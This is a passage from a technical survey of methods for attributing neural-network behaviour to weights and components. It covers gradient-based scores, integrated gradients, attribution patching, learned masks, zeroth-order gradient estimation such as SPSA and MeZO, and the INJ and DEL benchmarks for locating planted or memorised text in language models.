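For redundant weights, whether a method is local, meaning that it stays close to the trained network, can matter as much as whether it uses gradients. Weight×gradient and the gradient-free method of single removal are both local, since they change weights only slightly or only one at a time, and they fail in the same way. Integrated gradients and gradient-free Shapley values, which also evaluate networks in which several weights are smaller or missing, both succeed.

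Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. With hidden values of 3 and 1, for example, integrated gradients matches the proportional split rather than the Shapley values. The result also depends on the number of points in the average. With ten equally spaced points ending at the trained network, only three lie below the cap, so $a$ and $b$ get 0.6 each. With one point, the trained network itself, the method reduces to weight×gradient and both get 0.

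A path from zero weights is less convincing in a deep network. If a signal passes through 50 linear layers, scaling every weight to 90% of its value reduces the output to about 0.5% of its original size. Residual connections and normalisation weaken this effect in a transformer, but the scaled-down networks along the path may still not perform the behaviour, even though their gradients contribute to the score. Researchers more often apply integrated gradients to activations, with a path from one input to another.

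*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) discusses a theorem about methods whose scores add up to the total and whose scores for a sum of functions are the sums of their scores for each function. Such methods, which include integrated gradients and Shapley values, can do no better than guessing when used to predict how the output responds to small changes. The three-weight example shows how this can happen, since $a$ scores 0.75 and $c$ scores 0, yet a small change to either has no effect. A non-local score may be good at detecting redundancy but useless for predicting the effect of strengthening a weight by 1%.

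### Attribution patching

The straight-line estimate also works for activation patching. Replacing an activation $n$ with its value from a corrupted prompt changes the metric by about

$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{corrupted}}) - n(x_{\text{clean}})\big)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\bigg|_{x_{\text{clean}}}$$

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each activation in the network, using two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts.

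In the three-weight example with a corrupted input of $(0, 0, 0)$, attribution patching gives zero for all three hidden values, because the slope at the clean input is zero. Measuring the slope at the corrupted input approximates denoising instead. The sum entering the cap is then zero, so the slope is 1 for $h_1$ and $h_2$, and each gets an estimate of 2, compared with a true denoising effect of 1.5. The estimate is still nonzero for the right two values.

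Arora and colleagues point out that attribution patching is the older input×gradient method under a new name, and that it equals integrated gradients with a single step. With more steps, integrated gradients mixes the two prompts' embeddings in different proportions and averages the gradients at those mixtures. Expected gradients, a variant, picks one random mixture per pair of prompts, so each pair still needs only one backward pass, and the average over many pairs covers the whole range of mixtures.

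### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for activations that have a large effect when actually patched but get a low score from attribution patching, and many of those they found were queries and keys. When a head already gives almost all its attention to one token, the softmax is nearly flat, so the gradient there is close to zero.

Suppose a head's attention to a token is $1/(1+e^{-q})$, where $q$ is 8 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. The attention falls from 0.9997 to 0.12. The slope at $q = 8$ is 0.00034, so the straight-line estimate of the fall is 0.003, more than 250 times too small.

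The improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax exactly with the patched query or key. It then multiplies the change in the attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights, so it uses a linear approximation only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all the queries and keys takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

The estimate can also fail when large effects of opposite sign nearly cancel, because a small error in one effect can be large relative to the total. Suppose an activation raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the straight-line estimate overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is 0.001, one hundredth of the true value.

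AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. When it blocks the layer that carries the −0.90, the estimate is 1.00, so the average cannot be close to zero. Kramár and colleagues checked three activations that this step had raised from very low ranks. In two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times as large as the total effect, as expected if the direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

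On an example prompt pair in Pythia-12B, the softmax correction accounted for most of the improvement for attention activations. The layer-by-layer passes add noticeable computation before any patching begins. Finally, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the low-scoring activations, which gives a statistical bound on the size of any missed effect.

### Redundancy inside the softmax

*GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the three-weight example inside an attention head, which recomputing a single softmax cannot fix. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens that both have the value 1, and gives almost none to a third with the value 0. The output is 1. Lowering the attention score of either of the first two tokens shifts attention to the other, so the output stays at 1 unless both scores are lowered.

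The gradient is close to zero for the same reason. Write $s_k$ for the attention weight on token $k$ and $g_k$ for the slope of the metric with respect to that weight. The slope with respect to the attention score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j} = s_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k s_k\,g_k\Big)$$

The bracket is the difference between token $j$'s contribution and the weighted average contribution of all the tokens. If every token that receives much attention contributes the same, this difference vanishes, and the components that helped set the attention scores get no credit.

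To see how common this is, Edin and colleagues selected attention patterns in Llama 3.2 1B in which several tokens contributed substantially. Removing the two largest attention scores together usually had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. They measured the effect at the attention head rather than at the model's output so that compensation by later components would not affect the measurement.

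Their method, GIM, leaves the forward pass unchanged but uses a flatter softmax in the backward pass. With attention weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and slopes of 1, 1 and 0, the formula gives 0.010 for each of the first two tokens. Raising the softmax temperature from 1 to 2 changes the weights to about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, which raises the result to 0.042 (leaving out a constant factor for the temperature). This helps only if a token with a different slope receives noticeable attention at the higher temperature. If the third token starts with a weight of one in a hundred million, the gradient stays close to zero.

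GIM also holds the scale of layer normalisation fixed and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations. The halving comes from AttnLRP. For a product $uv$, input×gradient gives $u \cdot v$ to the first factor and $v \cdot u$ to the second, so the total is twice the product. Halving each share makes the total equal $uv$. AttnLRP applies the halving to products of queries and keys, of attention weights and values, and of the two parts of a gated neuron.

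### When a single removal is the yardstick

All these repairs are meant to bring gradient scores closer to the measured effect of an intervention. But an intervention that removes one part at a time can understate that part's importance when other parts compensate for its loss. If the gradient score and the measured effect disagree, we can't tell from the disagreement alone which is wrong.

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small four-layer transformers to either reverse or sort short lists of numbers, then tested them on longer lists. For each of the 16 attention heads and 4 MLPs, Ye compared the size of the gradient with the accuracy lost when the component's output was set to its mean. The rank correlation averaged 0.72 over nine training runs for reversal and 0.27 over ten runs for sorting, with individual sorting runs ranging from −0.18 to 0.64.

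On the sorting task, the errors varied by layer. Heads in the second layer tended to have large gradients but small removal effects, and Ye calls such components "gradient bloats". Heads in the last layer tended to have small gradients but large removal effects, and Ye calls these "hidden heroes".

However, the gradient bloats did contribute to accuracy on sorting. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. The joint effect was 14 times the average single effect, but at most about seven times the sum of the separate effects, because each joint removal involved at least two components. The joint effect ranged from 10 points in one run to 73 in another.

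Ye concludes that the gradient overvalues the early heads because it cannot account for redundancy. For sorting, the same numbers support the opposite reading, that the single removals undervalued heads that mattered as a group. When Ye removed the two most extreme components of each kind, the sorting models lost 25.4 points without the bloats and 13.9 without the heroes. The reversal models lost more without the heroes (36.4 points against 10.1), which is better evidence that the gradient failed.

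Ye also tests a simpler score than weight×gradient, using only the size of the gradient, adjusted for the number of weights. This score measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes, so there is little reason to expect it to equal the effect of removing a component. The study covers only models with 20 components and one narrow task, so it is unclear whether the pattern by layer holds in large language models.

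### Learned masks

A researcher can use gradients to search directly for a group of components that work together. A mask gives each component a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps its activation and 0 replaces it with its activation on another prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts the mask while the model's weights stay fixed. Earlier methods of this kind add a penalty for keeping too many components, and usually need a separate training run for each group size.

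Matryoshka attribution learns one ranking for all sizes. Every component $i$ has a score $s_i$, which starts at zero, and each training step has four parts:

1. Choose a random number $k$ of components to keep.
2. Compute the mask $\alpha_i = 1/(1+e^{-(s_i + c_k)})$, with the constant $c_k$ chosen so that the mask values add up to $k$.
3. Run the model, setting each component's output to $\alpha_i$ times its own value plus $1-\alpha_i$ times its value on the other prompt.
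4. Backpropagate from the behaviour metric to the scores and update them.

Components with higher scores keep more of their own activation at every $k$. Arora and colleagues prove that after the first step of ordinary gradient descent, the expected scores are integrated gradients with a constant subtracted and more weight on the middle of the path. In the three-weight example, this step already ranks $a$ and $b$ equally, above $c$. Later steps measure slopes in networks where the less important components are mostly replaced, so the scores start to reflect how the remaining components work together.

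The table covers attention heads and MLP blocks on 12 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each ranking, Arora and colleagues keep a growing share of the top components and measure how much of the model's logit difference this recovers. The score is the area under that curve, and a random ranking gets about 0.25. They don't report averages for activation patching, so the averages here are simple means of the 12 results.

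| Method | Backward passes per example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, denoising | None | 0.28 |
| Activation patching, noising | None | 1.15 |
| Attribution patching | 1 | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 5 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 10 | 1.30 |
| Expected gradients | 1 | 1.31 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 1.32 |
| GIM | 1 | 1.31 |
| DBM, an earlier mask method | 1 | 1.48 |
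| Matryoshka attribution | 1 | 2.06 |

Expected gradients scores almost three times as high as attribution patching with the same number of backward passes. The two methods differ only in where they measure the gradient, so much of the poor reputation of gradients may come from measuring them at a single point. Several gradient methods also score higher than activation patching, which attribution patching is meant to approximate. This is possible because the test keeps or replaces many components together, and the effects of replacing single components are poor predictors of the combined effect. Shah and colleagues found the same when removing components from image models.

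The rules for attention also matter, since RelP, which resembles AttnLRP but freezes the attention patterns, scored only 0.72. GIM scored level with AttnLRP, so its flatter softmax brought no visible gain on these tasks. AtP\* has results for only eight of the combinations, where it scored within 0.03 of a separate version of attribution patching. Arora and colleagues also found that the rankings disagreed mainly about MLP blocks and much less about attention heads.

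Matryoshka attribution's lead may partly reflect its training, which maximises the same logit difference that the test measures. Without any updates to the scores, its result falls to 1.33, about the same as integrated gradients. A ranking can also score higher by leaving out components that oppose the right answer, as in the tests of LTP. Arora and colleagues therefore add a measure of how often the right answer still scores higher than the wrong one, giving more weight to small groups of components. On that measure, Matryoshka attribution and ten-step integrated gradients both score about 0.47.

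Smaller units make the training harder to set up. For single MLP neurons, the Adam optimiser with its usual settings worked worse than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each update by the typical size of the gradient, which removes most of the information about which neurons have large effects. Raising the constant added to the divisor from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$ solved the problem.

The same approach can score weights if the mask mixes the weights of two versions of a model instead of its activations on two prompts. Arora and colleagues use this method to find a small share of the weights that accounts for a change in behaviour after fine-tuning. They score whole rows of each matrix, so every weight in a row gets the same score. The method also needs a version of the model without the behaviour. For a skill learned during pretraining, such as arithmetic, an earlier checkpoint is the obvious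 choice, but it would differ from the final model in many other skills too.

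## Estimating gradients from differences in loss

A researcher can estimate the gradient without a backward pass by changing the weights slightly and measuring how much the loss changes. The methods below also work with a behaviour metric in place of the loss.

### Finite differences

The simplest method changes one weight at a time. The central difference moves the weight up and then down, which takes two passes per weight. A one-sided difference moves it only up and subtracts the loss of the unchanged model, so $d$ weights take $d + 1$ passes instead of $2d$, but the estimate is less accurate. For $L = w^2$ at $w = 3$, where the true slope is 6, a step of 0.1 gives 6.1 with the one-sided difference and 6.0 with the central one. Smaller steps reduce this error until the two losses are so close that rounding error obscures their difference.

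For a large model this is as impractical as removing each weight in turn, and central differences take twice as many passes.

### Moving every weight at once

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which James Spall published in 1992, moves all the weights together. It draws a random vector $z$ with one entry per weight, usually from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes

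$$\hat g = \frac{L(\theta + \varepsilon z) - L(\theta - \varepsilon z)}{2\varepsilon}\, z$$

The fraction is a single number that, for small $\varepsilon$, is close to $g \cdot z$, the slope of the loss in the direction $z$, where $g$ is the true gradient. Multiplying this number by $z$ gives each weight a value proportional to its change. One such random change and its two forward passes are together called a probe.

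Suppose two weights have gradients 3 and 1, and the entries of $z$ are random signs. If both weights move up, the slope is 4 and the estimate is $(4, 4)$. If the first moves up and the second moves down, the slope is 2 and the estimate is $(2, -2)$. Neither estimate is right, but their average is the true gradient, $(3, 1)$.

### MeZO and the random seed

The vector $z$ is as large as the model, so storing it would double the memory. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, avoid this by storing only the seed of the random number generator, from which the computer can produce the same $z$ again whenever it needs it. Each step of their method, MeZO, works as follows:

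1. Choose a seed, generate $z$ piece by piece, and add $\varepsilon z$ to the weights in place. Run the model and record the loss.
2. Reset the generator to the same seed, subtract $2\varepsilon z$, and record the loss again.
3. Reset the generator, add $\varepsilon z$ to restore the weights, and compute the slope from the two losses.
4. Reset the generator once more and move each weight against its estimated gradient.

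Estimating gradients from differences in loss needs about as much memory as running the model. On a single 80 GB GPU, MeZO, which uses this method, could fine-tune a model with 30 billion parameters, while backpropagation with the Adam optimiser could handle only 2.7 billion. On a 13-billion-parameter model, the best MeZO variant came within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks, using a twelfth of the memory. It took 20,000 steps instead of 625, though each step was faster.

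For attribution, the researcher would skip the last step, leaving the weights unchanged. The researcher can average the estimates over many probes by using the seeds and slopes to rebuild the average one matrix at a time, without needing an array as large as the model.

MeZO can also use metrics that have no useful gradient. Malladi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a 350-million-parameter model, directly on accuracy and raised its score on film-review sentiment from 79.0% to 92.7%. Attribution could use accuracy in the same way, but only with steps large enough to change some answers.

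### Forward-mode differentiation

Forward-mode differentiation computes the slope in a direction exactly, with no step size to choose. Alongside each intermediate value, the program computes that value's rate of change in the chosen direction. To differentiate $w^3$ at $w = 1$, it starts with the value 1 and the rate 1. Multiplying by $w$ gives $w^2$ the value 1 and, by the product rule, the rate 2. Multiplying by $w$ again gives $w^3$ the value 1 and the rate $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 1 = 3$. A central difference with a step of 0.1 would give 3.01. *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses* (2022) defines this slope as the limit of a finite difference as the step shrinks to zero.

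Forward mode needs less memory than backpropagation because the computer can discard each pair of numbers once it has computed everything that depends directly on them (*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, 2026). Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (*Gradients without Backpropagation*, 2022) put the typical running time of forward mode at one to three times that of the function alone, and that of backpropagation at five to ten times, though both vary a lot between programs. For language models, Malladi and colleagues estimate that forward mode needs slightly more than twice the memory of inference, because $z$ has to stay in memory.

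Forward mode is gradient-free, but it needs a derivative for every operation, so it cannot use accuracy as its metric. Each run also gives the slope in only one direction, so recovering the whole gradient takes one run per weight. Baydin and colleagues therefore measure the slope along a random direction and multiply it by that direction, as SPSA does. This estimate is right on average, but *Beyond Backpropagation* (2024) notes that its variance grows with the number of parameters. Forward mode removes the error from the step size but not the error from using too few probes.

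### How many probes one weight needs

The size of that second error follows from the formula. For small steps, the estimate for weight $i$ from one probe is

$$\hat g_i = z_i \sum_j g_j z_j = g_i z_i^2 + z_i \sum_{j \neq i} g_j z_j$$

The first term averages to $g_i$, the right answer. The second averages to zero, but on any single probe it mixes in the gradients of all the other weights. When the entries of $z$ are normal, the first term has variance $2g_i^2$ and the second has variance $\lVert g\rVert^2 - g_i^2$, where $\lVert g\rVert^2$ is the sum of all the squared gradients. The terms are uncorrelated, so with $n$ independent probes

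$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_i) = \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2 + g_i^2}{n}$$

A typical weight among $d$ has $g_i^2 = \lVert g\rVert^2/d$. The standard deviation of its gradient estimate falls to the size of the gradient itself at $n = d + 1$ probes, and even then the estimate has the wrong sign about one time in six. For eight billion weights, this takes 16 billion forward passes, as many as central differences would need to measure every gradient without this noise. Scoring billions of individual weights by random probes is therefore impractical.

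*An Educated Guess* (Hübotter, Thill and colleagues, 2026) derives the error of the whole gradient vector. When the probes have normally distributed entries, the expected squared error is $(d+1)\lVert g\rVert^2/n$. Guessing zero for every gradient gives a squared error of $\lVert g\rVert^2$, so by this measure SPSA is more accurate than that guess only when the number of probes, $n$, exceeds $d + 1$.

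Weights with unusually large gradients need fewer probes. If one weight accounts for 1% of $\lVert g\rVert^2$, about 100 probes reduce the noise in its estimate to the size of its gradient. But distinguishing it from eight billion other weights takes roughly 4,000 probes, because the largest of their estimates will be more than six standard deviations from zero by chance.

MeZO can use one probe per step because training does not need accurate values for the individual gradient entries. If the slope along $z$ is positive, a small enough step against $z$ lowers the loss, and if it is negative, a small enough step along $z$ does. Over thousands of steps, the errors partly cancel. Malladi and colleagues also argue that the speed of training depends on the number of directions in which the loss curves appreciably, which may be far smaller than the number of weights. These advantages do not carry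 over to attribution, which needs accurate individual entries because they are its result.

### Reducing the number of dimensions

Dividing the model into blocks does not reduce the total number of probes, because a block of $s$ weights needs about $s$ probes and all the blocks together still need about $d$. *Elucidating Subspace Perturbation in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2025) likewise shows that training with random sparse, low-rank or block perturbations should converge at similar rates on average.

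An informed choice of weights can do better. *Wanda-Guided Sparse Perturbations for Efficient Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Wen, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses Wanda scores to choose which weights MeZO perturbs during fine-tuning. For attribution this would be circular, since it requires a ranking of the weights before the probes begin.

Another option is to perturb a layer's outputs instead of its weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is $\delta_i x_j$, where $x_j$ is the input the weight multiplies and $\delta_i$ is the sensitivity of the loss to the output it feeds. A forward pass already computes $x_j$, so only $\delta_i$ has to be estimated for each output. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces the number of unknowns from 16.8 million to 4,096.

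In a transformer, however, each token has its own sensitivities. For this matrix, a text of 1,000 tokens has about 4.1 million of them, already a quarter of the number of weights. At 4,096 tokens the two numbers are equal and the advantage is gone. Hübotter and colleagues also warn that the advantage weakens when a network reuses the same weights many times or when the researcher perturbs several layers at once.

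### Scoring attention heads

Models have few enough components for SPSA to be feasible. In a model with 1,024 attention heads, each head can be given a gate, like Mozer and Smolensky's dial, that multiplies its output by 1 in normal use. SPSA then has 1,024 unknowns, and it takes about 1,000 probes, or 2,000 forward passes, for the signal to equal the noise for a typical head. Ablating each head once takes 1,025 passes, including one for the intact model, and directly measures the effect of removing each head.

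SPSA could save passes if a few heads dominated. If a head had 10% of the squared gradient, its score would be four standard deviations from zero after about 180 probes, or 360 passes. But the researcher would have to know in advance that a few heads dominated, and the score would still be only a linear estimate of the effect of removing the head.

### Choosing neurons for fine-tuning

Li and Bhaskara (2025), in *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning*, use SPSA to decide which parts of a language model to train. They call each row of a weight matrix a neuron and score it by

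$$\hat\eta_i = \Big|\sum_{j \in \text{row } i} \theta_j\,\hat g_j\Big|$$

They call this score zeroth-order Taylor importance. It is the row's weight×gradient score with the SPSA estimate in place of the true gradient. They divided the training data into calibration sets and averaged 2,048 estimates in total, which takes 4,096 loss evaluations. They then trained only the highest-scoring rows of each matrix. The table gives accuracy after training 128 rows per matrix, about 2% of the parameters.

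| How the rows were chosen | Llama 2 7B, common sense | Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | Llama 3 8B, common sense | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 69.8% | 22.5% | 76.1% | 42.5% |
| Largest weights | 74.5% | 22.9% | 80.6% | 46.1% |
| Zeroth-order Taylor | 74.4% | 23.5% | 81.3% | 55.1% |

Li and Bhaskara did not compare these scores with exact Taylor scores on the Llama models because they considered that the exact scores required too much computation. They used exact scores to choose neurons in four image models, and the resulting accuracy ranged from 0.6 percentage points lower to 1.3 points higher than when choosing those with the largest weights. Accuracy after fine-tuning is therefore an insensitive test of whether the scores are right.

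They concede that 2,048 estimates are fewer than their theory requires, and that the selection probably misses more than a fifth of the true top 10% of neurons. The variance formula suggests that the scores are much less reliable for a typical row. The noise in a row's score has a standard deviation of about $\lVert\theta_{\text{row}}\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert/\sqrt{n}$, while the true score cannot exceed $\lVert\theta_{\text{row}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{row}}\rVert$. The matrices they trained in Llama 2 7B have about 1.36 million rows. For a row with an average share of the squared gradient, the noise after 2,048 estimates is about 26 times the largest score the row could have. A row would need about 660 times the average share for its largest possible score to match the noise, and more for its actual score to do so if its weights and gradient were not perfectly aligned.

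Since the noise is proportional to $\lVert\theta_{\text{row}}\rVert$, rows with large weights tend to get high scores whatever their gradients are. So for most rows, the method is a noisy version of choosing the largest weights, which would explain why the two methods do about equally well on common-sense questions.

Li and Bhaskara tried six selection sizes, from 16 to 512 rows per matrix. Without dropout (a technique against overfitting), the zeroth-order scores gave the best GSM8K result in 11 of the 12 combinations of size and model. They report only one result per setting, but luck is an unlikely explanation for this pattern. The selected set as a whole probably carries some information about the task, perhaps through a few rows with very large gradients, but that does not make any individual row's score trustworthy. Li and Bhaskara leave open whether the neurons they select play a distinctive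 role in the task.

A researcher who already suspects a particular neuron does not need random directions. If $z$ equals the neuron's weights and is zero everywhere else, two passes give the neuron's total weight×gradient score without sampling noise. But setting those weights to zero in the model takes only one pass beyond the intact run, and shows what the model does without them.

### Small steps near a flat metric

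Small steps miss the same effects as weight×gradient. In the three-weight example, each probe measures a difference of exactly zero, so $a$, $b$ and $c$ all score 0 however many probes the researcher runs. Forward mode gives the same result.

Larger steps can help. As Park and colleagues point out, SPSA with a finite step estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the average loss over random changes of that size. If the steps are large enough to bring the sum entering the cap below 1.5 on some probes, $a$ and $b$ get positive scores on average, while the score of $c$ averages zero. In a language model, however, random changes of comparable size to every weight at once would probably destroy the behaviour along with the model's other abilities. To reach the point where a backup matters, one would have to change a few chosen parts by a large amount, as ablation does.

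## Tests of which methods find the right parameters

Nobody knows in advance which weights of a trained language model produce a behaviour, so researchers can't check an attribution method against a known answer. They use three kinds of test instead. They can train chosen weights to hold new information, then check whether the method finds those weights. They can remove the parts that the method ranks highest and measure the damage to the behaviour. They can also measure the damage to other behaviours, to test whether those parts are specific to the one being studied. Christ and colleagues combined the last two tests in their pruning experiments with MathNeuro.

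Judging attribution methods by how well they match one trusted method is circular, as Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA*. This measures how far two methods agree, and both could be wrong.

### What a random control has to match

Removal tests usually compare the located set of weights with a random set. The comparison is fair only if the two sets differ only in how the researcher chose them. They need to contain the same number of weights, because removing 2% of a model's weights tends to do more damage than removing 1%, whichever weights they are.

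Random control sets also need the same spread over layers as the neurons a method selects. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, found that removing neurons from the bottom layer of a language model damaged its memory of all kinds of text. Suppose a method takes half its neurons from that layer in a 48-layer model. A random control drawn from the whole model would take only about 2% of its neurons from there. Removing the method's neurons would then do far more damage than removing the control's, even if the method had picked its neurons within each layer at random.

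A control that is concentrated in too few layers can make a method look better than it is. Chang and colleagues found that removing neurons from a single layer erased much less of a memorised text than removing the same number from many layers, except when the single layer was the bottom one. In their main experiments, they therefore made every method, including random choice, select the same percentage of neurons in each layer, and they did not remove neurons from the bottom layer in the removal test.

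For individual weights, a good control would also match how the weights are distributed across the model and how much they contribute to a layer's output. Removing the 8,193 weights of one neuron silences it completely, whereas removing 8,193 weights scattered over the model may change thousands of neurons slightly. The control weights should come from the same kinds of matrices, because a weight in an attention head does a different job from one in an MLP. Wanda's top weights are large or have large inputs by definition, so removing them changes a layer's output more than removing typical weights would. The control would therefore need weights with similar contributions to show that a method has found more than large contributions.

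Outperforming even a well-matched random set of components is weak evidence that a method has found the right ones. Li and Subramani found that ablating components located for a different task damaged performance nearly as much as ablating those located for the task being tested.

### Planting a sentence in known neurons

Chang and colleagues built two benchmarks, INJ and DEL, and ran the same five methods on both. INJ (for "injection") uses 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models were all trained on older text.

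For each sentence, the researchers started from a fresh copy of the model and picked a random 0.1% or 1% of its MLP neurons. They trained only the outgoing weights of those neurons until the loss on the sentence fell below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% per token. They then scored attribution methods by recall, the share of the trained neurons that a method selected.

Two of the five methods are gradient-free. One is single removal, with the loss on the sentence as the metric. The other is a forward-only score that multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the norm of its outgoing weights and averages the result over the tokens.

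The other three use backpropagation. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from zero to a layer's actual activations. Slimming learns a mask over the neurons, keeping the loss on the sentence low while a penalty pushes the mask values down. Most values end up between 0 and 1, although the test later removes each neuron entirely or leaves it intact. Hard Concrete is similar, but it adds random noise during training and pushes the values towards exactly 0 or 1.

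The table gives recall when 0.1% of the neurons hold the sentence and each method selects 0.1% in every layer. Because the two sets are the same size, recall also equals the share of selected neurons that are correct.

| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT2-XL (1.5B) | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4% | 47.5% | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Slimming | 58.9% | 35.4% | 48.3% | 48.5% |
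| Single removal | 54.1% | 14.3% | 16.5% | Not run |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5% | 13.8% | 18.0% | 29.3% |
| Activation × weight norm | 11.1% | 7.5% | 21.6% | 34.0% |
| Random | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

All five methods did far better than chance, and the results barely changed when the researchers planted the sentences in different neurons or doubled the number of sentences. Single removal was too slow to run on the largest model.

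The learned masks did clearly better than the other methods on the three larger models. The researchers chose the correct neurons at random, so the masks didn't have the unfair advantage of being tested on the same quantity used to train them. Matryoshka attribution may have had that advantage.

Single removal and integrated gradients did almost equally well, so the use of gradients does not explain why some methods did better than others. Chang and colleagues suggest that the masks did better because they evaluate many neurons together, while the other methods evaluate each one individually. The size of the models fits this explanation. In the smallest model, 0.1% of the neurons is about 37, and in GPT2-XL it is about 307. If a sentence is spread over eight times as many neurons, each can contribute less, and the rest can better compensate for the loss of any one.

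Recall was lower when the sentence was stored in 1% of the neurons and the methods selected 1%. On Pythia 6.9B, Hard Concrete found 36.8% of those neurons, integrated gradients 12.8% and the activation score 7.9%.

Chang and colleagues rank the activation score, which is gradient-free, last overall. However, it beat integrated gradients on both Pythia models when the sentence was in only 0.1% of the neurons. When the methods could select five times as many neurons, the gap on Pythia 6.9B widened, with the activation score at 59.5% and integrated gradients at 39.6%.

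This may be partly an artefact of planting. The score includes the norm of a neuron's outgoing weights, which are the weights the researchers trained. If a few neurons have to store a whole sentence, training may enlarge their outgoing weights, which would raise their scores whether or not those neurons matter. Ranking neurons by the norm alone would show how much of the result this explains, but that was not one of the five methods.

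Recall also depends on the assumption, which Chang and colleagues acknowledge, that all the trained neurons help to produce the sentence. Some may contribute nothing, and missing those would not be a real error. To recite a definition, the model also needs more than the neurons where training stored the new information. It uses neurons that already helped it continue "also known as" or spell a common word. A method that picks one of these has found something the behaviour depends on, but the benchmark counts it as a mistake.

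### Removing the neurons behind memorised text

DEL (for "deletion") uses passages that the models had memorised in ordinary training. The Pythia models' training data is public, so Chang and colleagues searched it for passages that each model could continue almost word for word, giving the model 32 tokens and asking for the next 48. They found 505 passages for each model. For GPT2-XL, they collected 105 by hand, including poems, famous quotations, software licences and contact details. They used five passages per model to tune the methods and the rest to test them.

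For each passage, the researchers set the neurons selected by a method to zero, then measured the share of tokens in the continuation that the model still predicted correctly. They did this for that passage and for all the other memorised passages. The table gives the fall in this share, in percentage points, after zeroing 0.5% of the neurons in each layer.

| Method | GPT2-XL: target / others | Pythia 2.8B: target / others | Pythia 6.9B: target / others |
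|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 / 4.8 | 53.2 / 10.5 | 57.7 / 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 / 6.4 | 45.1 / 7.0 | 48.7 / 11.3 |
| Single removal | 46.1 / 4.8 | 25.9 / 2.5 | Not run |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 / 3.4 | 30.3 / 2.1 | 32.3 / 4.9 |
| Activation × weight norm | 29.5 / 4.7 | 25.5 / 6.1 | 26.8 / 8.1 |
| Random | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

The learned masks again did best when the methods were ranked by damage to the target. The activation score came last on all three models, though it nearly matched single removal on Pythia 2.8B. The activation score's good recall on the planted sentences did not carry over to text that the models had memorised by themselves, which is some evidence that planting had favoured it.

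Single removal did not perform best, even though the test itself consists of removing neurons. The test removes more than a thousand neurons together, and the effects of removing them one at a time poorly predicted the combined effect, as in Shah and colleagues' image models.

The second number in each cell is Barez and colleagues' measure of specificity, the damage to the target divided by the summed damage to target and controls. On Pythia 6.9B, it is 0.80 for Hard Concrete and 0.87 for integrated gradients, so integrated gradients seems more specific. Chang and colleagues describe a trade-off between erasing the target and sparing everything else.

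However, Hard Concrete and integrated gradients did different amounts of damage. When Hard Concrete removed only 0.1% of the neurons in Pythia 6.9B, the score on the target passage fell by 29.2 points and the score on the other passages by 3.8, a specificity of 0.88. Integrated gradients needed five times as many neurons to do similar damage to the target, and it did slightly more damage to the other passages. The same comparison slightly favours Hard Concrete on GPT2-XL, but it favours integrated gradients on Pythia 2.8B (2.1 points of damage to the other passages, against 3.7). Much of the trade-off therefore comes from comparing the methods at equal numbers of neurons instead of equal damage to the target.

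The choice of control behaviour matters at least as much. Chang and colleagues also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on 2,048 ordinary text samples. After Hard Concrete removed 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia 6.9B, perplexity rose only from about 15.2 to 15.8. Tests on the other memorised passages show that many of these neurons also help the model recite different texts. A researcher who used ordinary text as the only control would miss this and conclude that the neurons served little besides the target passage.

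In GPT2-XL, part of this damage fell on related passages. Removing the neurons for one postal address often damaged other addresses, and there was similar confusion among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The method may be imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for related texts, in which case a perfect method would give the same result. DEL cannot show which explanation is right because nobody knows which neurons the model actually uses for each text. INJ cannot either, because the researchers planted each sentence in a separate copy of the model, so there was no second planted sentence to damage.

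Both benchmarks are also limited to MLP neurons, so they don't cover attention heads or rank individual weights. DEL removes neurons by setting them to zero, so some of the measured damage may be what Li and Janson call spoofing.

Neither benchmark includes Wanda or weight×gradient. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* reports that, for weights linked to safety, SNIP did slightly better than Wanda in instruction-tuned models, and both did better than random selection. The three differed little in a base model.

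### Planting personal data in single weights

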